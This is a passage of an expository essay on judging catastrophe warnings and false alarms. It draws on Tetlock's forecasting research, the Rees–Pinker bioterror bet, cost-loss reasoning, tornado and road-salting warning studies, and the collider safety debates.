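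Many warnings are conditional, saying that a disaster will happen unless governments act. If nobody acts and nothing happens, the warning has failed. If governments act and nothing happens, they may have averted a disaster, or there may never have been any danger, and the listener needs other evidence to decide which. Sometimes he can partly correct for the action. If the source gave a 10% chance without action, and the measures taken could have halved the risk at most, the outcome tests a forecast of at least 5%. The listener should make these allowances only if the original warning stated the condition, since otherwise the source could excuse any failure by pointing to something that somebody did.

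A source can also repeat the same warning with a later date each time. Suppose it says in 1990 that a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and says the same in 2000 and 2010. If the catastrophe hasn't happened by 2020, the source has warned about only one danger, but three of its warnings have passed without the catastrophe. If its figures were right, the chance of this was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. We can multiply the figures even though the danger is the same, because the source gave each later figure knowing that the catastrophe hadn't happened in the earlier decades.

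A good forecaster's expected date for a catastrophe can keep moving back. If a danger has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the average wait is always 100 years, however long the calm has lasted, so the expected date moves back by a year with each calm year. This shift is no reason to distrust a source that gave the yearly figure from the start, but a moving date is a strong reason to distrust one that said three times that the catastrophe was certain within ten years.

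The count must also include the warnings that came true, because even one can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a source gave each of ten dangers a 10% chance, and a cautious critic gave each 1%. If none of the ten happened, the record would favour the critic by 2.6 to 1, but if exactly one happened, it would favour the source by about 4 to 1.

A warning should count as a hit only if the catastrophe itself occurs, not if something associated with it does. Paul Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered the economist Julian Simon, who expected human life to keep improving, fifteen bets on measurable trends such as fish catches, firewood supplies and the gap between rich and poor. *Truth Serum*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, discusses an evaluation of these bets. Taken at face value, Ehrlich and Schneider win eleven, Simon wins one, and three are too uncertain to call. But firewood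 per person can fall because people have grown rich enough to stop burning it, so eleven wins of this kind would do little to restore the credibility of someone who had predicted mass starvation.

### When "might" can mean anything

The calculations above need a probability, but most warnings don't contain one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues point out in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. Ten failed warnings favour the sceptic by 2.9 to 1 if each meant 0.1, and by ten billion to 1 if each meant 0.9.

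When the catastrophes don't happen, the source will naturally say that by "might" it meant a small chance. Often this will be true, since people do use the word that way. A listener who can't tell may accept the explanation if he applies the same figure to the next warning. If "might" meant 2% in the ten warnings that failed, it should mean 2% in the eleventh. The source can't use the word to suggest that a disaster is likely and then, when none happens, say it meant a remote chance.

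A source's actions at the time can help show what it meant by a warning. People who thought a famine 90% likely would probably have stored food or moved their savings, and talked about what to do after the famine as well as how to prevent it. A source that did none of this may have meant a small probability all along, or may not have meant much by the warning.

### How forecasters defend failed predictions

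Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examines how experts respond when their predictions fail. Jason Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, writes that for almost twenty years Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points between three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock collected more than 27,000 predictions. According to Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, the experts were 80% confident on average and right less than 40% of the time. Most of the questions concerned ordinary politics and economics, so these figures can't be applied to warnings of catastrophe, but experts make similar excuses in both areas.

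In 1988, for instance, Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. Overall, Caplan reports in *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, experts who said they were at least 80% certain of a prediction were right only 45% of the time. Yet experts who should have been surprised by events stayed nearly as confident in their understanding of politics as those with less reason for surprise.

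CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists three of the defences for a failed forecast in its summary of Tetlock's book: the timing was off, it was a close call, or it was bad luck. Any of them may be true. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian could point out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. A near miss is some evidence that the danger was real, so this is a fair reply from someone who had put the chance of a crackdown at 30%, but it helps someone who had said 95% much less.

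When a forecaster says that a failed warning nearly came true, a listener can check whether the forecaster also admits to having nearly been wrong in other cases. Tetlock found that experts committed to a theory tended to dismiss suggestions that history had nearly proved it wrong, while experts whose forecasts had failed readily said they had nearly been right.

A source that gets the timing wrong may still be right that a danger exists, but we have less reason to trust the next date it gives. Bad luck can explain only so many failures. If a forecaster correctly gives each of n unrelated catastrophes a probability p, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − p)^n. A single warning made at 90% will fail one time in ten, so this will happen to every good forecaster now and then. Three such warnings will all fail only one time in a thousand, which makes bad luck a much weaker explanation.

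Another defence Tetlock describes, which matters especially for warnings, is that overwarning was the right mistake to make. Some experts who had overestimated the strength of the Soviet Union in the 1980s said that this had been prudent, because underestimating it would have been worse. That can be a good reason to warn about something improbable, but not to give a false probability. If a source says it gave 10% to be on the safe side when it believed 1%, it has admitted to the tenfold overstatement in the example above. The listener should then read its next 10% as 1%, which is lower than the 3.5% that ten failures alone would have left.

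Tetlock did not treat every defence of a failed forecast as an evasion. But the experts who were most confident beforehand were the most likely to use such defences. Those who relied on them strongly tended not to lower their confidence, while mistaken experts who did without them tended to lower theirs. The forecaster's next statement is therefore a better test than how plausible the defence sounds. Someone who was unlucky may reasonably carry on as before, but someone who was wrong about timing should be less precise about the next date.

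### The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

Rees once issued a warning that was much more specific than most. On Long Bets, a website where people stake money on dated predictions, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a disaster with a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker bet against him in 2017, and the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* gives the stake as $400.

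In their joint article *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees 2021), Rees and Pinker set out their reasons. Rees thought that modern biology was putting the means of mass killing within reach of small groups and even individuals. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still could engineer a superbug. He also argued that predictions of doom are easy to make and had all proved false.

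The prediction named an event, a size and a date, but no probability. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that the site requires even odds and pays the winnings to charity. Rees may therefore have thought the disaster as likely as not, or thought it much less likely but been happy to risk $400 to draw attention to it. He said that he fervently hoped to lose. If he meant 50%, a failed prediction would favour a sceptic who gave zero by 2 to 1, and if he meant 10%, by only 1.1 to 1. *A devastating bioterror attack by 2025?* (Anthony, 2018), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, avoided this problem by collecting probabilities from forecasters, whose median was 15%.

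Covid-19 then easily passed Rees's threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley counts at least 500,000 confirmed deaths in the first half of 2020 and a further 1.4 million in the second. But Rees had worded his prediction to exclude natural pandemics, so the outcome of the bet depended on whether the virus had spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men thought the question was still too open to settle the bet and agreed to wait.

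In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, says that they borrowed the criterion and the deadline from Metaculus because their own bet was "too-vague-to-settle". The Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim ...*, resolved as "No", so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

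The result is very weak evidence that Rees's warning was a false alarm. Ridley went through the eleven agencies shortly before the deadline and found hardly any that seemed likely to take a position. Most had expressed no view, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Suppose that, if the virus escaped from a laboratory, there was a 5% chance that two agencies would say so in time. A "No" then had a probability of 95% if there was a leak and nearly 100% if there wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 against a leak.

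Pinker agrees that winning the bet does not resolve the scientific question. He told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, which means he thought the event Rees predicted had probably happened. Rees also thought the odds had moved towards a leak. Fortune reported in December 2024 that there was no consensus and that most agencies and scientists believed the virus had come from animals. In August 2026 Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's response to Covid-19, called a laboratory leak the most likely explanation, according to Turley (2026) in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*. Anyone assessing Rees's record should not count this warning as a failure until the origin is clearer.

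A commenter on UnHerd argued in 2021 that if a bioerror had caused the pandemic, we should pay more attention to people like Rees than to Pinker. The argument has some merit, because an improbable event is stronger evidence when it happens than when it doesn't. If Rees meant a 50% chance and a doubter gave 5%, a confirmed leak would favour Rees by 10 to 1, while a confirmed animal origin would favour the doubter by only 1.9 to 1. But a confirmed leak would mostly be evidence about accidents in biology. It would be much weaker evidence about the other dangers in Rees's book, and it wouldn't overturn Pinker's data on the long decline of violence and disease.

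Caplan, who had won 14 bets out of 14, argues on Econlib that most single bets prove little, but that a person who wins ten out of ten almost certainly has superior judgement. This is persuasive for bets on events that could easily go either way, but much less so for bets against catastrophes. Someone who bet at even odds against 14 unrelated catastrophes, each with a real chance of 5%, would win every bet 49% of the time. The bettor would only need to know that each catastrophe was less likely than not, which hardly anyone disputes. Testing whether the bettor can tell a 5% danger from a 0.5% one would require bets at much longer odds, or stated probabilities for a great many dangers.

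## Why a careful source may give many false alarms

A person can be nearly certain that a catastrophe won't happen and still be right to warn about it. People fit smoke detectors in houses that will probably never burn, because a detector is cheap and a fire could destroy their home or kill them. A less likely danger deserves a warning when the precaution is less burdensome or could prevent more harm. When precautions are easy to take and the possible losses are large, even a source with excellent judgement will give mostly false alarms.

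### When a precaution pays

Suppose a shopkeeper keeps $100,000 of stock in a basement beside a river, and moving it upstairs for the night costs $1,000. If he moves it, he pays $1,000 whether or not the river floods. If he leaves it and the probability of a flood is p, he loses p × $100,000 on average. Moving the stock is therefore the cheaper choice whenever p is above 1%. In general, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L pays when

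p > C/L

This is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to work out what a forecast is worth to the people who receive it.

Suppose the shopkeeper receives 100 warnings, each on a night when the chance of a flood is exactly 1%. He should expect one flood, and 99 nights on which he carries boxes upstairs for nothing. Heeding all the warnings costs him $100,000, the same as the one flood would have cost, so he breaks even at this threshold and gains at any higher probability. If the chance were 2% each night, he should still expect no flood after 98 of the warnings, but heeding them all would save him $100,000 on average.

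Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Each time the boy calls, six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, which costs them $60 in total. A wolf would take about three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his alarms may then be false. Aesop's boy was lying, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms, so they would have ignored an honest boy too.

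The 90% is an upper limit, because the boy will sometimes have much stronger evidence of a wolf than he needs to raise the alarm. If every probability from 0 to 100% came up equally often, only 45% of his alarms would be false. But when a danger is rare, there is hardly ever strong evidence of it, so most warnings are given when the probability is just above the threshold, and the false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no event follows) stays close to its limit.

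L is the loss that the precaution would prevent, which may be much less than the whole loss. If carrying the stock upstairs saved only half of it, the shopkeeper's threshold would be 2%. The size of a catastrophe therefore justifies a very low threshold only if the precaution would prevent enough of the loss.

### Trading misses for false alarms

An experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) shows how the threshold affects a source's record. Students played a manager deciding whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night carried a $5,000 penalty, so salting paid when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid advised salting whenever that chance reached a threshold, which differed between groups. Everyone had the same weather, with 18 freezing nights.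 The last column gives the total cost to a manager who always followed the advice.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Misses | Cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

All four rows use the same forecasts, so none reflects better knowledge of the weather. Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% removes 30 false alarms and adds 11 misses. The town's costs are lowest at 20%, the threshold set by the cost-loss rule, where nearly two-thirds of warnings are false alarms. The threshold with the lowest false alarm ratio costs the town $15,000 more.

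A high false alarm ratio doesn't prove good judgement either. Someone who picked 45 of the 60 nights at random would expect a false alarm ratio of 70%, close to the 64% of the best advice. But he would miss four or five freezes instead of two, and following him would cost about $67,500. A listener who wants to tell a careful source from a guesser has to check the misses as well as the false alarms.

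According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, tornado forecasters in the United States adopted "a higher threshold for warning" while their skill stayed the same. They now raise fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

### More warnings than anyone can act on

The cost-loss rule treats each warning as if it were the only one. A town with $10,000 to spend may receive twenty warnings that all pass the rule's test, but if each precaution costs $1,000, the town can act on only ten of them.

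The town can allow for this by counting what else the money could do. Roulston and Smith do the same for the villagers, who mainly lose the work they would otherwise have done. Suppose the shopkeeper could instead spend his $1,000 on mending the roof, which would save him $5,000 on average. Moving the stock is then the better use only if it saves more than $5,000 on average, which requires more than a 5% chance of a flood instead of 1%. Every good use for the money raises the threshold for the others, and the same is true of time and attention. Pinker's objection that a long list of dangers draws effort away from the most serious ones is a strong one here, and the town should rank its warnings and act on the best ten.

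The cost-loss rule is also hard to use when the loss is enormous. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 trillion, the rule favors taking it whenever the probability of the loss is above one in 100 million. Nobody can tell a probability that small from one a hundred times smaller, so a source could use the rule to defend a warning about almost anything. The rule justifies false alarms only if the source's probabilities are roughly right, and nobody can check that from the source's record when the probabilities are this small.

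### How people respond to false alarms

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor of Carnation, Washington, drove to the evacuation site each time the emergency alarm sounded. After several false alarms, he waited there and nobody came. People who have had many false alarms respond less to the next warning, which researchers call the cry wolf effect.

The effect may lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The amount of notice people had affected casualties about as much. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National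 Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked whether they had taken shelter, protected their property or looked for more information. In counties where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had done any of these things were about 18% lower. Yet the people interviewed had little idea how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated them at 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false alarms. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between people, a county's actual ratio did not predict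 how common its residents thought false alarms were.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, who estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms. The actual average for their counties was about 87%. The actual rate did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. Asked how false alarms affected them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of them.

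### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different places. An area with many false alarms may also have weaker houses, poorer residents or tornadoes that are harder to see on radar, and any of these could affect how many people die. Simmons and Sutter allowed for other influences on casualties, but they had no data on whether people took shelter. Their figures may therefore include the effects of the place as well as of the false alarms.

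The two surveys may disagree because Trainor and colleagues interviewed people in only 17 places. Everyone in a county shares the same false alarm ratio, so a few unusual counties could make the result misleading even with 804 interviews. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution, and only 11% of the households they tried took part. Chance differences between samples are a less likely explanation, because the margins of error in Lim and colleagues' results allow the odds of action to fall by about 6% at most for each ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio, well short of the 18% in Trainor and colleagues' survey.

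Lim and colleagues studied many more counties but measured each one poorly. The counties had received about 13 tornado warnings each over five years, so one extra tornado could move a county's ratio by eight points. For about 30% of the people surveyed, the ratio was 100%. Such random error makes a real effect harder to detect. The survey also relied on people's memories of what they had done, and it counted collecting supplies, as well as going to a safe place, as protective action.

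Neither survey found that people knew their county's ratio, so the ratio can hardly have influenced them through their beliefs about it. Repeated false alarms might still have reduced their trust, even if they didn't keep count. Many people also define a false alarm differently from forecasters. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described an event that didn't happen as predicted, 35% described a warning given without good reason, and 7% mentioned tests or faults in the system. Surprisingly, people who perceived more false alarms took more action. This may be because someone who spends an hour in a cellar is more likely to remember that no tornado came.

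Experiments avoid the differences between places by assigning people to warnings with more or fewer false alarms. In the road-salting experiment, one group's aid advised salting at a 10% chance of freezing. That group's decisions cost about $37 more per night, on average, than those of the group with a 20% threshold. It also trusted the forecasts less, rating them 2.3 instead of 2.6 on a six-point scale. LeClerc and Joslyn call the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Too few warnings also made people follow the advice less, possibly because it had missed so many freezes. This happened in the group with the 40% threshold, although it trusted the forecasts as much as any other group did.

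Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a larger experiment online with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants received 500 points in each of ten seasons and could lose them all if the season's weather was extreme. Before each season they saw a forecast and said how much they would pay for protection. One group's forecasts overstated many of the risks, so 48% of its first nine seasons brought a false alarm, compared with 13% for a group with accurate forecasts. In the tenth season both groups received accurate forecasts. Among participants who then got a warning, those in the group with many false alarms offered 305 points on average, and those in the other group offered 330. The effect was small (a fifth of a standard deviation) but lasting, since false alarms in the first three seasons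 reduced the offers about as much as those in the last three.

The evidence suggests that false alarms make people respond less, but usually by a modest amount. The experiments are better evidence of a causal effect than the tornado studies, although losing points in an online game is very different from deciding whether to leave home.

### What people do and what they should believe

None of this settles how far a listener *should* discount a warning. People may lose trust in a trustworthy source or keep trusting an untrustworthy one, and the two experiments include an example of each mistake.

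In the online experiment, the forecasts with many false alarms were exaggerated. By design, an extreme season followed about 72% of the warnings from the accurate forecasts, but only 43% of those from the exaggerated ones. Someone who knew these rates and wanted the highest average payout would have cut their offer from about 360 points to about 220. Nine seasons are too few to learn the rates exactly, but the participants' cry wolf effect, a cut of 25 points, still looks much too small.

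The road managers made a different mistake. With the 10% threshold, the aid advised salting on 56 of 60 nights. Freezes occurred on 32% of those nights and 30% of all nights, so a manager who treated the advice as weak evidence was right. But salting saved money on average whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%, so it still made sense to follow the advice. Salting every night would have cost $60,000, while never salting would have cost $90,000 in penalties.

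A listener who has just had a false alarm should therefore ask why it happened. If the source claimed a 70% chance when the evidence supported 30%, the listener should adjust its next estimate downwards. But the false alarm is no reason to trust the source's judgement less if it correctly estimated a 10% chance and warned because the precaution was easy to take.

### Warning less often or giving the probability

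A source can keep its listeners by warning less often. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that ignores warnings more readily as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the source issues a warning, so if it warns at 30%, 30% of people respond. When precautions cost little compared with the potential loss, the best threshold is then about 58%, however small the ratio of cost to loss becomes. That is close to the 60% at which the UK Met Office issued its early warnings of severe weather.

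A source that warns only when the chance of disaster reaches 58% will have an impressive record, but it will not warn of a 50% chance. It will know no more than it did when it warned at 1%. Raising the threshold may also do little to reduce losses. Roulston and Smith found that it cut average losses by less than 5% when high probabilities were rare and the public was very impatient with false alarms.

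A source can instead state the probability and let listeners apply their own thresholds. A comment on *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, distinguishes two boys whom villagers might easily confuse. One says that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The other shouts that there is a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%, and people will learn to ignore him as they ignore car alarms. Both boys may have the same information, but only the first lets a shepherd with a large flock and a villager with no sheep make different decisions.

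LeClerc and Joslyn tested both remedies. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to people's decisions or to how closely they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice at the 20% threshold improved both and saved about $59 per night. In the online experiment, too, the probability in the forecast affected people's offers more than their history of false alarms did.

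*Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) notes that people who are given probabilities tend to make better decisions, but still fall short of the best they could do. Small probabilities cause particular trouble. In an earlier experiment with the same road-salting task, where salting was worthwhile at probabilities of 17% or more, people who saw a probability between 17% and 23% salted less often than people who saw only a temperature, apparently because a 20% chance seemed too small to act on. Someone who hears of a 1% chance of catastrophe may dismiss it even more easily, so the source should also explain why 1% is enough to justify the precaution.

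Explaining a false alarm afterwards can also help. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. Mackie compares a warning that no disaster follows with fire insurance on a house that never burns down. The comparison is fair, but insurers can work out a reasonable premium from records of many thousands of fires, and there are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened.

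## How to score past warnings about colliders, the Y2K bug and grey goo

An engineer warns a council that a bridge may collapse within ten years, and six years later the bridge is still standing. He may have mistaken rust stains for cracks, in which case there was never any danger. The council may have replaced the bad bolts and prevented a collapse. The bridge may have had a 10% chance of falling and happened not to fall. Or it may still fall in the remaining four years.

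People can say "it didn't happen" about any of these outcomes, but each should count differently in the engineer's record. His warning was a false alarm if there was no danger, and a hit if the council prevented a collapse. If he warned of only a small chance of collapse, the fact that it didn't happen should hardly change his record. If the period he warned about isn't over, only the years that have passed should count.

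The bridge looks the same in all four cases, so the council needs other evidence to tell them apart. It could test the old bolts for cracks, or look at a bridge of the same design whose bolts nobody replaced. Physicists did something like testing the bolts when people feared that particle colliders would destroy the Earth. Countries that did little to fix the Y2K computer bug are like the bridge whose bolts nobody replaced. Fears of "grey goo", a swarm of tiny self-copying machines, are harder to score because nobody has built such machines.

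### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law-review article, traces the public alarm to a letter in *Scientific American* that July, in which a reader named Walter Wagner raised the concern that RHIC might create black holes. In Johnson's account, Wagner gave no probability for this.

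The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, tried to reassure people by replying in the same issue that black holes at RHIC were not credible. In the same reply, he raised the more frightening possibility that the machine might produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about RHIC's safety soon spread through the media.

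Strangelets would contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing until the whole Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist to examine the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, their report, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, the collider must be able to make them, and they must have a negative charge. The physicists thought each one unlikely.

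Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, also provided evidence. Some are heavy nuclei that strike other nuclei about as hard as those in an accelerator do. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that iron nuclei have collided on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times in five billion years, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

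Cosmic rays also limit the estimated probability of vacuum decay, a feared collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by 10^47 gives a probability of at most 2 × 10^-36 that RHIC would cause vacuum decay. Rees also wrote *Our Final Hour*, and a list of his warnings would leave out this influential argument against one way for the world to end.

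One weakness of the evidence from the Moon is that cosmic rays there hit nuclei at rest. The fragments fly off at high speed, which makes them much less likely to interact with other matter than the almost stationary fragments that can form when two collider beams meet head-on. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999) therefore considers cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which can also leave slow fragments. New stars would sweep these up, and a dangerous strangelet would convert its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the risk from RHIC had to be below about two in a billion per year.

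Johnson quotes these physicists as concluding that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At a risk of two in a billion per year, we would expect one disaster in that time, so their limit is less reassuring than it sounds.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for other ways the evidence from cosmic rays could fail. Jaffe and colleagues accept that some exist. For example, a strangelet might decay before reaching a star but last long enough to do harm on Earth. Kent points out that such gaps do not affect the theoretical reasons for doubting that RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet, and Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on those reasons.

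Some who remained uneasy had strong credentials. Francesco Calogero, an Italian theoretical physicist who had accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of a nuclear disarmament organisation, complained in 2000 that many colleagues cared more about public relations than stating the facts objectively. The American judge Richard Posner concluded in 2004 that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

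The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, was designed to collide protons at seven times the energy of its nearest rival. In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. According to Johnson, the court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the physics.

Opponents of the LHC warned of black holes, vacuum decay, magnetic monopoles (particles with only one magnetic pole) and an explosion of the machine's helium coolant. These are better counted as one mistake than as four, because they were all about the same machine and most had much the same rebuttal. For every warning except the coolant explosion, CERN answered that cosmic rays would already have caused the disaster.

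*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that by 2008, advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators of the time could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity may be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed that process.

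*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, June 2008) examines what would happen if black holes made by a collider did not evaporate. Those that kept an electric charge would be harmless, because cosmic rays would have made them too, and the Earth would have stopped them long ago and survived. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth, so its survival is little evidence that they are safe. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed such stars well before the ages they are known to reach. All other kinds would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it.

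The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) confirmed the conclusion of a 2003 study. Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Nobody should be as confident as a probability of 10^-40 implies, because the argument behind it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is sound. The total risk is

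P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of disaster. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

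| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total risk when the report says one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |

One chance in 1,000 of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals give. The argument from supernovae takes about 30 steps, and if each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Scientists also make mistakes when the stakes are plainly high. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one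 form of lithium.

The RHIC reports had flaws of their own. Johnson writes that a Cambridge physicist found serious mathematical errors in both of the early safety papers, which made the risk look smaller than it was. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap, in the reasoning about how much observers can learn from their own planet's survival. Their corrected argument still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in an argument for safety does not necessarily mean there is danger.

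Ord and colleagues used their formula to ask how sure of the LHC's safety we would have to be before running it. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk to 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for such a low figure and called for more analysis before the machine started.

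Their critics reply that this method would treat any invented danger as a serious risk. A reader of Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post about the paper, made up the "pencilet". In this theory, all matter tends to become a pencil, and dropping one hard enough will convert the universe. The reader assumes a one in 10,000 chance that the physicists are wrong about this, and a 10% chance that pencilets are real if the physicists are wrong. That makes the risk one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths every time somebody drops a pencil.

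Ord and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They answer that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That addresses what to do about such a warning, but a listener may still want to know how far to believe it.

The reader's 10% is too high. A bad argument that pencils are safe is not evidence that they are dangerous. If the argument fails, we should return to roughly the credence we would have had without it, which for pencilets is close to zero. The total risk is a weighted average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it fails, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The formula can therefore stop a safety report from making us too confident, but it can make an absurd danger look serious only if someone enters an unreasonably high risk.

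It is much harder to say what we would have believed about black holes at the LHC without the safety argument. Published theories implied that the machine might make black holes, which nobody could say of pencilets, but they also implied that the black holes would evaporate. Another commenter objected that nobody can determine this probability, and that the LHC papers had received far more scrutiny than an average journal article. Both points are fair, and they make any exact total unreliable, but they don't bring it anywhere near 10^-40.

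*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess risks in public debate, recommends considering who is raising the concern as part of its answer to Pascal's mugging, the problem of enormous imagined stakes. If a safety argument fails, a listener has to rely on whatever made the danger seem worth considering. A warning from a physicist with a good record would then deserve more weight than one from a stranger.

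### How the collider warnings should count

The laws of physics either allow a collider to make something that destroys the Earth or they don't. Astronomical evidence makes it very likely that they don't, and therefore that the feared danger never existed. But someone who in 1999 put the chance of disaster at one in a million did not necessarily make a mistake. That figure expressed uncertainty about the physics, and it was reasonable while the safety arguments still had gaps.

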